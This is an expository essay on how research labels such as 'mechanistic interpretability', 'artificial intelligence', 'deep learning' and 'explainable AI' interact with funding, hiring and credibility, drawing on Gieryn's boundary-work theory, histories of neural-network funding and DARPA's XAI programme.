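# How boundary work around research labels shapes funding, hiring and credibility in AI

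## What boundary work is and how a research label can have effects

Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for arguing over where a field begins and ends, with authority, resources or autonomy at stake. A small example comes from research on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in "mechanistic interpretability", wrote a popular guide to that field. He counted activation patching, a technique that alters a model's internal signals to see which of them change its output, as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper that used it to edit a model, but he did not count that paper as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, cite the guide as evidence that the word often indicates who wrote a paper rather than what they did.

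Interpretability is research on making the workings or outputs of AI models understandable to people. Mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, the type of program these models run on. Explainability, or explainable AI, aims to give users understandable reasons for a system's outputs. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value, though researchers disagree about which people and how much the word covers. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI or, in a narrower use, catastrophic harm from advanced systems.

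The use of labels like these can rise along with funding and jobs for many reasons. A label effect, in the strict sense, is a difference in funding, hiring or reception caused by the name of the work rather than its content.

### Gieryn's theory and his three cases

Philosophers and sociologists long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory is one that evidence could in principle refute, and the sociologist Robert Merton pointed to norms such as organised scepticism. Gieryn (1983) observed in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* that people draw the line every day without settling that question. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and journal editors reject some manuscripts as unscientific. Gieryn instead asked how scientists draw the line when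 they speak to the public and to politicians. He defined boundary work as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to build a social boundary between science and some other activity.

His first case is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and wanted public money and a place in education for science when scientific careers in Britain were scarce. Two groups stood in his way. The clergy had influence over schools and universities and claimed authority over natural events; when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in the 1870s, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Engineers and craftsmen had built the steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons believed they had done so without scientists' help. Tyndall described science as empirical and practically useful when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and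 worth having apart from any use, like Homer's *Iliad*, when he argued against the engineers.

Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith. Science is both empirical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasized whichever side suited the opponent he faced. Gieryn writes only that the ideology "seems" to have improved the fortunes of science, and he is right to be cautious. Public spending on civil research had reached £2 million by 1914, or 3.6 percent of all civil expenditure, but a rise in spending after a campaign of speeches is weak evidence that the speeches caused it. Tyndall also lost some of these contests. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses from 1866 until he resigned in protest in 1882, and the Board preferred the engineers' recommendations to his.

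In the second case, both sides claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh claimed to judge people's character from the bumps on their skulls. Their chief advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a man of science until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that religious ambitions had corrupted his judgment, that his theories were too vague to test and that he appealed to the public over the heads of experts. Part of this was ordinary criticism. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. But the anatomists were also protecting their reputations and posts from the phrenologists, who promised a complete science of man.

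Combe's opponents won. He did not get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, the School of Arts refused phrenologists its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists meanwhile adopted selected ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder, so some of its content was accepted even though phrenologists were excluded. Researchers can observe a label effect only when the content of a piece of work is separated in this way from the name it goes under.

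Gieryn's last case, barely a year old when he published, concerned the Reagan administration's fear that the Soviet military was drawing on open American research. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The following month a panel of the National Academy of Sciences argued that university research yields basic knowledge rather than instructions for building hardware, that it had contributed very little to the leak, and that the government should leave nearly all of it unrestricted. It also reminded legislators that basic research underpins the country's technological lead, and hinted that federal funding had been flat for too long. The panel stressed the difference between basic and applied research when defending scientists' freedom from control, and played it down when making the case for funding.

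From these cases, Gieryn concluded that boundary work can be expected in three situations. People who want to expand their authority into a rival's territory emphasize the contrast with the rival, as Tyndall did. People who want to keep authority and resources to themselves exclude competitors with words such as "pseudo" or "amateur", as the anatomists did. And people who want to protect their autonomy blame outsiders for bad consequences, as the panel did when it pointed to espionage and illegal trade. Gieryn added that the same style is "no doubt useful" for separating specialties within science, but he supported this with little more than a quotation from a history of biochemistry. Applying his theory to AI labels therefore extends it to disputes where everyone may already count as a scientist and people are competing for a grant programme or a conference track.

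### Why vague names last

The parties often leave a boundary vague for decades, even when much depends on it. Two later ideas help to explain why.

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment limits where species live. He depended on amateur naturalists, trappers, university administrators and a wealthy patron, Annie Alexander, few of whom needed to know or care about his theories. What these groups had in common was specimens, field notes and the state of California. The collectors' maps of the state marked trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps filled the same outline with shaded zones drawn from ecological theory. Star and Griesemer call something that several groups use together but understand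 differently a boundary object. It has to be "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and still robust enough for everyone to recognise. They conclude that groups can cooperate successfully without consensus.

The arrangement depended on shared rules as well as flexible meaning. Grinnell imposed strict, simple rules for preserving an animal, labelling it and recording where and when it was caught, and without them the specimens would have been of little use to him. A word like "alignment" may let a company, a philosopher and a grant officer gather under one heading while meaning different things by it, but the word alone does not give them shared rules for recording their work.

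The other idea is the umbrella term, a broad name that joins varied research to a goal that funders or policymakers care about. In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, Rip and Voß (2013) trace the use of "nanotechnology". Histories of nanotechnology now routinely highlight the scanning tunnelling microscope, but its inventors did not use the word in their 1986 Nobel lecture. In the 1990s many scientists working at the nanoscale were happy to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry. After President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, scientists began to stress the word in their proposals, research centres put it into their titles, and other governments joined what became a funding race. Publishers had launched 18 "nano" journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

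Eric Drexler had done more than anyone to popularise the term "nanotechnology", which he used for his vision of machines that build things molecule by molecule. Boundary work began once the term attracted large budgets. Established researchers called Drexler's vision science fiction, he called their work superficial, and he lost the dispute. Funders also came to expect more from research that carried the label, and by the late 2000s policymakers wanted it to be visibly relevant. One Dutch consortium had framed its themes as basic research with possible applications, but its successor had to tie much of its work to energy, water, health and food.

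This is better evidence than Tyndall's budgets, because in some places the name changed while the institute stayed the same. It still does not show how much money went to work that would not have been funded under its old name. In sustainability research, Rip and Voß describe a grey zone between dedicated new efforts and the relabelling of ongoing work purely to make it eligible for funds, but they do not try to measure how much research falls in that zone.

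### The cycle of credibility

A grant is connected to the other things at stake. In the mid-1970s the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) uses his notes to argue that scientists work mainly for credibility, rather than for rewards such as prizes and citations. By credibility, the book means the ability to go on doing science and to have others believe the results. A credible researcher wins money, which pays for equipment and technicians, who help to produce data. The data support an argument, the argument becomes a paper, and other scientists read the paper because they need reliable information for their own work. If the paper is useful to them, the researcher's standing rises and the next grant is easier to win. The cycle has no end point, and each form of credibility is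 valuable because it can be converted into the next.

After ten years of work, Dietrich, one of the scientists in the book, had fewer than eight citations a year and no award. Then he moved to the institute, where a senior colleague happened to put him to work on peptides, short chains of amino acids that were in great demand as a subject. The same amount of work now had much more impact, and he received attractive offers from Germany, where few people had his specialty. His case is weak evidence for the value of a field's name, because he changed his topic, colleagues and employer in one move, and Latour and Woolgar give much of the credit to the institute's resources and the people he worked with there.

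The cycle also suggests a limit to what a name can achieve. Diabetes researchers adopted the hormone somatostatin because it suppressed a source of noise in their measurements, even though it came from an unrelated field. In another case, one striking experiment drew a crowd into a new area. For a while, excitement about the field substituted for evidence, and people published speculation with no experiment behind it. Then negative results piled up and many left.

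### How a label could act on funding, hiring and credibility

A label could enter this cycle at several points in the funding process. When a foundation announces a programme for "AI safety", a researcher who has never used the phrase may not apply, or may fail the first screening. Programme staff then sort applications by the terms in the title and abstract, so the choice of terms can affect how much money a project is eligible for and how many rivals it faces. For reviewers, a programme officer looks for people known under the same label, who will tend to recognise its methods, its open problems and perhaps the applicant. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention the millions that effective altruism charities have granted for mechanistic interpretability, and treat such grants as one reason why older researchers adopted the term. They do not compare the success of similar proposals with and without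 it.

Research labels affect hiring because people use them as search terms. A recruiter looks for a phrase in publications and CVs, a student who wants a supervisor looks for it on professors' web pages, and both miss people who describe the same work differently. Training programmes have a slower effect. A programme named after a field selects applicants who already use the name, teaches them the field's tools and introduces them to mentors and employers. After a few cohorts, people who use the label have different skills and contacts from those who don't. A label that at first indicated no real difference may therefore come to indicate a substantial one, and an employer can then reasonably rely on it.

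A paper's credibility depends on who reads it first. Authors choose a workshop or conference track partly by its name, and its reviewers know some literatures better than others, so a result that looks new to them may be familiar to reviewers elsewhere. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability can also leave out earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the guides' reading lists on language models often start in 2021 or 2022, although academics had published focused studies of such models' internals by 2016. Newcomers who follow these lists will cite the work on them, and those citations affect reputations and grants.

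### The selection problem

All of these steps are plausible, and each would lead to the same pattern in the records, with people who use the label doing better. But that pattern could appear even if none of the steps took place, because people who adopt a label also differ from those who do not in topic, skill and connections. Any of these differences could explain their success.

Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals, 100 with the word "alignment" in the title and 100 without. The reviewers ignore the word but favour applicants who have worked with a well-known laboratory, funding 40 percent of them and 10 percent of the rest. The word is popular at these laboratories, so 70 of the labelled proposals come from applicants who have worked with one, compared with 20 of the unlabelled proposals.

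| Applicants | With the label | Without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 28 of 70 funded (40%) | 8 of 20 funded (40%) |
| Less well connected | 3 of 30 funded (10%) | 8 of 80 funded (10%) |
| All | 31 of 100 funded (31%) | 16 of 100 funded (16%) |

The label made no difference when applicants had the same connections, as the two rows above the bottom one show. It appears to nearly double an applicant's chances only in the bottom row, which doesn't separate applicants by their connections.

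Real records are less complete. A funder may know where applicants have worked but not how well they write or whom they know, and an unrecorded difference can create the false appearance of a label effect just as easily as a recorded one. Comparing equally connected applicants can also understate the label's effect. If applicants got into the well-known laboratories because they used the label, their connections are part of its effect, and the comparison leaves that part out. Following the same researchers before and after they change their vocabulary helps account for fixed differences such as talent, but people tend to rename their work just when money for the new name is growing.

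The cleanest test of a label's effect would be an experiment in which different reviewers score the same proposals, with only the label varied at random. A difference in scores would then be an effect of the label. But the experiment would measure only the reviewers' reaction and would miss any earlier effects on who was eligible or who thought of applying.

### Does boundary work explain too much?

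Critics can object that the theory fits any outcome. It can explain a narrow definition of a field as an attempt to shut out rivals, a broad one as an attempt to expand, and the lack of one as convenient vagueness. In the National Academy case, Gieryn counts both drawing a line and blurring it as useful to scientists. If no behaviour could contradict the theory, it is of little help in deciding why a project won a grant.

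The concept of a boundary object is also easy to apply too loosely. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star (2010) complained that much of the work using her concept focused on flexible interpretation and neglected the rest of the model, including the working arrangements around the object. By that standard, a word does not qualify as a boundary object just because different people understand it differently. Star also warned that the concept is not useful at every scale.

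A simpler reply to the boundary work argument is that some labels mark real differences of method. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic", under which research must identify causal mechanisms inside the network that explain at least part of how an input leads to an output. In their example, the induction head, a model given the text "ABABA" can predict "B" because some of its components locate an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever came after it. The definition excludes studies that only test inputs against outputs, and studies that find a correlation between a model's internal activity and some feature of the text without showing that one causes the other.

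Anyone could apply that criterion to a stack of papers with the authors' names removed, which makes the theory of boundary work testable. If the papers that researchers call mechanistic are the ones that meet the criterion, method explains the boundary and sociology has little to add. If papers that meet it are left out, or papers that fail it are included, something else affects who gets the label, which may be interests, acquaintance or habit. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that few researchers still hold to the strict definition, so the second result is likely for "mechanistic", though not necessarily for other labels. Even a perfect match between label and method would not settle whether the label affects funding, because the same method might attract fewer grants under another name.

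## Names chosen with funders in mind, 1955 to 2015

The name "artificial intelligence" came into use through a funding request. In September 1955, John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) called for ten people to spend two months on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

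In his 1988 review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays on the field by philosophers and sociologists, McCarthy wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape "cybernetics", the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought the focus of cybernetics on analog feedback was a mistake, and he did not want to accept Wiener as a "guru" or have to argue with him. "Automata" had also disappointed him. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had collected papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, but only one or two had much to do with machine intelligence, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024). In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said that he had to call the workshop something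 and had a vague feeling that he had heard the phrase before.

McCarthy was recalling events from 33 and 52 years earlier. The 1988 version comes from a mostly hostile review of other people's histories of AI, and it suits a founder who wanted to stress how little he owed to Wiener. McCarthy doesn't say in either account that he chose the name to please the foundation. According to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*, the foundation's director of biological and medical research had met McCarthy and Shannon that June and was unsure whether such a visionary project would get money. The foundation gave $7,500. There is better evidence that McCarthy wanted independence from a rival authority than that he chose the name to attract money.

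Man Without Qualities' blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) reproduces a passage in which Herbert Simon disclaims responsibility for the term "artificial intelligence". His group at the RAND Corporation and Carnegie preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes", though he expected "artificial intelligence" to stay. Carnegie still became one of three centres, with MIT and Stanford, where the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) concentrated its AI funding in the 1960s.

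The name plays just as small a part in McCarthy's story of how he and Marvin Minsky started their project at MIT. In the Computer History Museum interview, he recalls that they met Jerry Wiesner, the head of an electronics laboratory, in a corridor and told him they wanted an AI project. They asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch. Wiesner also offered six graduate students, because he had promised to support six mathematicians on a large military contract and did not know what to do with them.

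### Perceptrons and the money for neural networks

Cybernetics had included two approaches to intelligent machines that became rivals around 1960. Symbolic AI, the approach of McCarthy, Minsky and Simon, uses programs that apply rules to symbols standing for facts and concepts. Neural networks, the other approach, consist of many simple connected units and learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with researchers and funders about how the two sides came to compete.

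In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research (ONR) presented Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, the best-known early neural network, to the press in Washington. ONR had paid for the work. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The demonstration was a simulation that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and it answered correctly 97 times in 100. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding, told Olazaran that ONR welcomed the publicity because a government agency needs it to keep public support.

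Researchers on the symbolic side responded with boundary work. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the main collection of early AI papers, because they judged progress there "barely discernible". Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert then set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. Minsky told Olazaran that neural-network researchers had been seeking money for bigger machines while they seemed to be making no progress. In his essay *One AI or Many?* Papert admitted to some hostility and to wanting to stop funding from being wasted on misleading applications. He also warned readers that he was not a neutral observer.

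Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The simplest example of the limits they had in mind is that a single unit cannot switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. For either input alone to switch it on, each weight must exceed the threshold. The threshold also cannot be below zero, because the unit has to stay off when both inputs are off. The two weights together therefore exceed the threshold too, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. A second layer of units solves this problem, but none of the main groups in the 1960s had a general method for training more than one layer.

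In the usual story, the book killed the funding. DARPA's own 1988 study of neural networks stated that the agency had largely abandoned them after Minsky and Papert pointed out this class of problem. The dates that Olazaran collected tell against that account:

- Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University gave up on training several layers and turned to other work in about 1965.
- The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) group ran out of money for its neural-network machine in 1966 and moved to robotics.
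- Rosenblatt kept going, but he had failed to win larger grants "well before" the book, according to Marvin Denicoff, who was at ONR at the time.

Denicoff's explanation was that Rosenblatt offered no large practical payoff. American science funding had grown more slowly since about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required military research to show a direct military use. At a memorial event for Rosenblatt in 1971, a Cornell colleague blamed the amendment for the loss of his grants and said the money had "melted like summer snow".

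All of these witnesses had an interest in the account they gave. Denicoff was defending the decisions of an office that had turned Rosenblatt down, and the colleague was speaking at a tribute to a friend. In 1981 Minsky boasted that the book had stopped thousands of papers. By 1988, when neural networks were back in favour, Papert pointed out that more than half of the book was favourable findings about perceptrons. Widrow directed the 1988 DARPA study, which led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, and a history of unfair neglect would help the case for that funding. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months.

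In a 1996 article, Olazaran argues that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book was officially taken to mean that neural networks were a dead end because symbolic AI was on the rise and needed legitimacy. His evidence supports this for the years after 1969. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered only single-layer machines, but many people treated their intuitive judgment about more complex ones as a proven result. The argument is less convincing for the years before. Widrow said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers and never succeeded, and the SRI researchers reported the same problem. The fall in funding began with this technical failure and tighter budgets, and the book probably did more to keep neural networks out of favour in the 1970s than to start the decline.

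Widrow's later career is the closest this history comes to separating a method's content from its name. He had developed the LMS algorithm, a learning rule, for neural networks, and after 1965 he used it in "adaptive filters", which cancel interference in antennas. Engineers at Bell Laboratories applied adaptive filtering to telephone lines. Even the cheapest modems came to use the algorithm, and each contained what Widrow called "a neural net with one neuron". The work succeeded outside the neural-network field, but its new task was also much easier, since one layer is enough to cancel an echo. The change of task therefore explains the success at least as well as the change of name does. When Widrow made this remark to Olazaran, he was a leader of the revived field and had reason to count the modems as a success for neural networks.

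### Avoiding "AI" after the cuts

Symbolic AI lost funding too in the 1970s. Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university research there, asked the physicist James Lighthill to survey the field. McCarthy explained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the council wanted help deciding on requests for support. Lighthill's 1973 report divided the field into advanced automation, computer-based research on the nervous system, and robotics. He concluded that automation should stay close to engineering and nervous system research close to psychology and neurobiology, while robotics should merge into the other two. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Olazaran cites, read this as a denial that AI had any territory of its own. Funding cuts followed in Britain, and later in American robotics.

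AI funding recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that try to reproduce a specialist's judgment from a large store of rules. Japan announced an $850 million computing project in 1981, and the American and British governments responded with their own projects. By the early 1990s companies had found expert systems hard to extend beyond narrow tasks, and investment had collapsed again.

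Many researchers then described their work as machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems. John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in 2005 that some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as dreamers. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) mentions researchers on machine intelligence who often did not consider themselves AI researchers. These accounts show that people thought the name would hurt them, but not how many grants anyone lost because of it. Some of the alternatives were also more exact. For example, a statistician who worked on speech recognition had good reason to reject a term defined by symbolic AI.

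### From "neural networks" to "deep learning"

Neural networks had meanwhile gone through a revival and a second decline. In the mid-1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists brought them back under the name "parallel distributed processing", with a method called back-propagation that could train several layers. Once there was a method that worked, the old name was no obstacle. About 160 people attended a neural-network meeting in Utah in 1986, and 1,500 went to one in San Diego the following year. Olazaran cites an estimate that the research community grew from 200 to 1,200 researchers between 1986 and 1988.

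By 2000 the label "neural networks" seemed to be a liability again. Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft Research wrote in 2003 that the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had noticed that papers with "neural networks" in their titles were less likely to be accepted. This correlation doesn't show that the words themselves hurt a paper's chances. Many researchers had moved to other methods by then, and the papers that still had the words in their titles may have been weaker, or reviewers may have disliked the method under any name.

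In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began to fund a small network of researchers that was led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. From about 2006 they increasingly called their work "deep learning". Members of the group have since described this as partly a rebranding, after years in which, they recall, reviewers dismissed neural-network papers almost on sight. Because their work later succeeded, they have an interest in remembering that treatment as harsh. The word "deep" was also a technical description of networks with many layers, which researchers in the 1960s had been unable to train.

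The name "deep learning" cannot have won Hinton's group its Canadian money, because CIFAR began funding the group two years before the name caught on. CIFAR called the programme "Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception", which was close to the older name, "neural networks". Larger sums came after 2012, when a network built by Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Before then, the new name may have helped the group recruit students and fill workshops, but nobody has measured that.

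### "Basic" and "applied" in two AI laboratories

Researchers also describe their work to funders with much older labels. Hoffman (2015), in *Thinking science with thinking machines*, followed two AI laboratories in the same American computer science department from 2004 to 2007. He recorded more than 200 meetings and demonstrations, interviewed every member and gave both laboratories pseudonyms. The Deep Reasoning Group built programs that reason by analogy and relied mostly on federal grants, including DARPA's. The Clever Minds Lab built tools for finding information and worked closely with companies.

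Members of the Deep Reasoning Group kept basic research apart from applications and ranked it higher, a habit that Hoffman calls partitioning. Their head told them not to write code just for a funder's demonstration, because it "destroys your soul in the long run". At the Clever Minds Lab, members often reversed the ranking and treated practical use as the source of good science, which Hoffman calls flipping. At other times they denied any difference between basic research and applications, which he calls collapsing. They also partitioned when it suited them, moving commercial work into a separate campus unit with its own budget, although the unit's research director also headed the laboratory.

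Funders and researchers sometimes disagreed about whether work was basic or applied. Donald, a researcher in the Deep Reasoning Group, had earlier worked on a DARPA-funded planning system for the Air Force. He considered it basic research, but DARPA's reviewers judged it too applied and ended the funding. He complained that the agency kept changing its mind about how applied it wanted to be. The head of the Clever Minds Lab similarly complained that reviewers called its proposals "really applied" because they rested on technology the lab had already built. A colleague joked that the lab should add more equations.

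In these episodes, researchers could describe the same project in more than one way, but a description helped only if the funder accepted it. The group depended on DARPA far more than the reverse. Hoffman tells the story of the lost grant from Donald's side, and applicants naturally prefer to think that they lost over a definition, when the reviewers may have objected to the work itself.

The field's name was also still awkward. When a visitor from a military contractor asked whether the Clever Minds Lab used artificial intelligence, a graduate student answered, "That's a loaded question!" and his colleagues laughed. He then said that they used AI as a toolbox.

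### Nanotechnology, where the boundary moved with the money

The use of a name is easier to follow over time in nanotechnology, the umbrella term whose spread Rip and Voß traced. *Field Expansion and Contraction*, a 2018 study of the field by the organisation scholar Stine Grodal, combined interviews and observation with texts that five communities produced from the 1980s to 2005: futurists, government officials, service providers such as consultants and investors, entrepreneurs, and university scientists. She used the texts to compare how each community defined nanotechnology over the years and whom it counted as a member.

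Futurists and government officials, who identified most strongly with the field, first widened its definition, which brought in allies and made the field look large enough to deserve a national programme. As money and attention grew, scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers claimed the name for work they were often already doing. The early promoters then worried that the word was losing its meaning, so they tried to narrow the definition and challenge members who might not belong. Many of the later arrivals had joined for the resources, and they dropped the name when it stopped being useful.

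Grodal's study is stronger evidence than a founder's memoir because she could compare what people wrote before and after the money arrived. But she mainly traced how money affected the use of a name, whereas a label effect would mean that the name influenced funding.

None of these histories shows one funder considering the same work under different names, which is the comparison needed to separate the two. The nearest substitute may be in the archives. In his 1988 review, McCarthy told historians who wondered why Rockefeller had paid for the Dartmouth summer to ask whether anyone at the foundation had written a memorandum at the time. He called old proposals and funders' internal memoranda "an important unused tool". They record what officers thought they were funding before anyone knew which names would last.

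## Explainable AI, a name set by a funding programme, from 2015

DARPA set the name "explainable AI" through a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), which it planned in 2015. It called for proposals in August 2016 and began work in May 2017. Many of its papers on the programme are public. The call for proposals, the answers to applicants and the budget papers are the closest sources in this history to the internal memoranda that McCarthy wanted historians to read, although they record what DARPA told outsiders rather than what its officers told each other.

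The phrase is older than DARPA's call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), which cites a 2006 paper titled *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Research on programs that explain themselves goes back to the 1970s. Early programs reasoned by rules and could list the steps they had taken, which researchers used to build explanations. Neural networks and other methods that learn from data leave no such record. DARPA described the problem as partly a result of AI's success, because the methods that worked best were also the hardest to understand.

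### What DARPA would pay for

DARPA wanted to help people who rely on an AI system without being experts in AI. One of its examples was an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity in a mass of data. The software raises many false alarms, so the analyst needs to know why it flagged something before deciding whether to report it. Each development team had to build a model and an interface that would explain the model's decisions to a user like this. The call suggested three ways to make a model explainable:

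- Deep explanation means changing a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or training a second network to explain the first.
- Interpretable models use a method that a person can follow directly, such as a short list of if-then rules.
- Model induction leaves the original model alone. Researchers vary its inputs, watch how the outputs change and infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

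For DARPA, then, an interpretable model was one kind of explainable AI. David Gunning, who managed the programme, and David Aha later explained the name in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). They write that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems easier to understand through effective explanations, and that the team was also interested in the psychology of explanation. They published this two years after work began, when it was easy to supply a tidy reason, but their account is supported by the 2016 call, in which DARPA asked for a separate team on psychology and planned to judge explanations by their effect on users.

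DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) includes a question from an applicant about whether research on trust between people and machines would qualify. DARPA answered that research on how explanations create trust was in scope, but the general problem of trust was not. A researcher who studied trust could therefore become eligible by turning to explanations, or perhaps by describing existing work in terms of them. A change of wording would not have been enough by itself, because applicants also had to say how they would test their system, and DARPA gave the interface as much weight as the model. Finding out how often the wording made the difference would require the rejected proposals.

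DARPA chose eleven development teams, and a twelfth under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition to work on the psychology of explanation. One of the eleven, led by Charles River Analytics, added and removed concepts that people recognise and recorded how each change affected a neural network. It then turned the results into a causal model and a written account for the user. The plan for evaluating the teams' work was to have users do the same task with full explanations, partial explanations and no explanations, and with an ordinary system that could not produce them.

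DARPA's published figures allow only an estimate of XAI's cost. Gunning's slides for a meeting of applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), projected 8 to 12 development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Eleven teams over four years would cost between $35 million and $88 million at those rates, not counting the psychology team or the evaluation. Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, put the Charles River team's contract at close to $8 million over four years, near the top of the range. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* from February 2018 includes XAI in a larger budget line of about $56 million for 2017 and $82 million for 2018, which sets a ceiling for those years.

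### The name spread further than the money

*Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) analyses more than 16,000 publications on explainable AI, collected from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. It found that use of "explainable AI" and related terms rose suddenly from 2016 and gradually displaced "interpretability", the usual word until then. The twelve teams DARPA funded cannot have written most of these publications, so most of the researchers who adopted its name must have done so without a DARPA contract.

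Work under the contracts began in May 2017, too late to cause the rise in 2016. The announcement could have contributed if researchers took it as a sign of where money was going, or if they simply liked the word. Journals were slower to pick up the term. *Multiplex coupling* (2026), a study of how to map research fields, searched the Scopus database for English-language articles published from 2015 to 2025 with "explainable AI", its long form or "XAI" in the title. It found 3,629, none from before 2017.

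A shared name makes papers easier to find. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) describes a collection of 5,199 papers, assembled by keyword search and by hand. The terminology had been scattered, but researchers had recently converged on keywords that made automatic searches more reliable. Being easier to find benefits researchers who use the label, though nobody has shown how many extra citations or grants it brought them.

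People who work under the name "explainable AI" do not necessarily draw on the same literature. *Multiplex coupling* also groups the articles by the earlier work they cite. Many of the groups share keywords such as "machine learning" and "deep learning" but draw on different papers, depending on the type of model and the explanation technique. One group relies on the papers that introduced "saliency" methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network's decision. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later defined their own work against these methods. Explainable AI fits the description of an umbrella term well because its users share a vocabulary but only part of their knowledge.

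### Does the field absorb criticism of AI?

Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat work at the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which has a direct interest in what counts as an adequate explanation. They wanted to know why such a large field had not agreed on a method, a set of definitions or a way to evaluate results. Three of their findings concern who writes the papers and what kind of papers they write:

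- Nearly 60 percent of the 100 most cited authors in explainable AI had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field. They came from other parts of computer science or from areas of application such as medicine, the second most productive discipline.
- Only 10 of the 100 most cited authors in AI appear anywhere in the collection, and only one of them helped to write any of its 100 most cited publications.
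- The share of literature reviews is at least five times as high as in comparable computer science topics.

Berkouk and colleagues hypothesise from these findings that leading AI researchers concentrate on improving models' performance, while a separate, lower-status group handles the demands that regulators, companies and the public make of those models. In their account, this second group keeps producing new explanation methods, which reassure outsiders and shelter the leading researchers from direct criticism. Berkouk and colleagues call this the field's "shield" function and stress that its researchers did not plan it.

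The idea took several years to develop. *Le champ de l'Explainable AI* (Berkouk, 2022) suggested that the field may have grown because researchers tend to split into ever finer specialities and because companies have an economic interest in how explanation is defined. Companies are helped by "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see a problem as the industry does. The 2025 article cites a 2024 survey for its results, *The field of explainable AI*, which Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat presented at a conference in July 2024. The survey's abstract describes a classification of more than 12,000 papers by what a technique calculates, what it examines and what is supposed to make its explanation right, but it contains none of the 2025 article's counts of authors or reviews. The article does not say how the three researchers ranked the authors or which topics they used for comparison.

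Each count has a more ordinary explanation. DARPA had asked every development team to combine machine learning with research on how people use computers, which partly explains the newcomers to deep learning. The absence of leading AI researchers is hard to judge without a baseline, since they may be just as rare in robotics or medical imaging. A search for a field's name is likely to find too many reviews, because a review of explainable AI almost has to use the phrase, whereas someone who invents a method can name the paper after the method. Reviews also attract many citations. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, lists more than a dozen surveys of the field with over 1,000 citations each. Writing a review was therefore a good way to advance in Latour and Woolgar's cycle of credibility.

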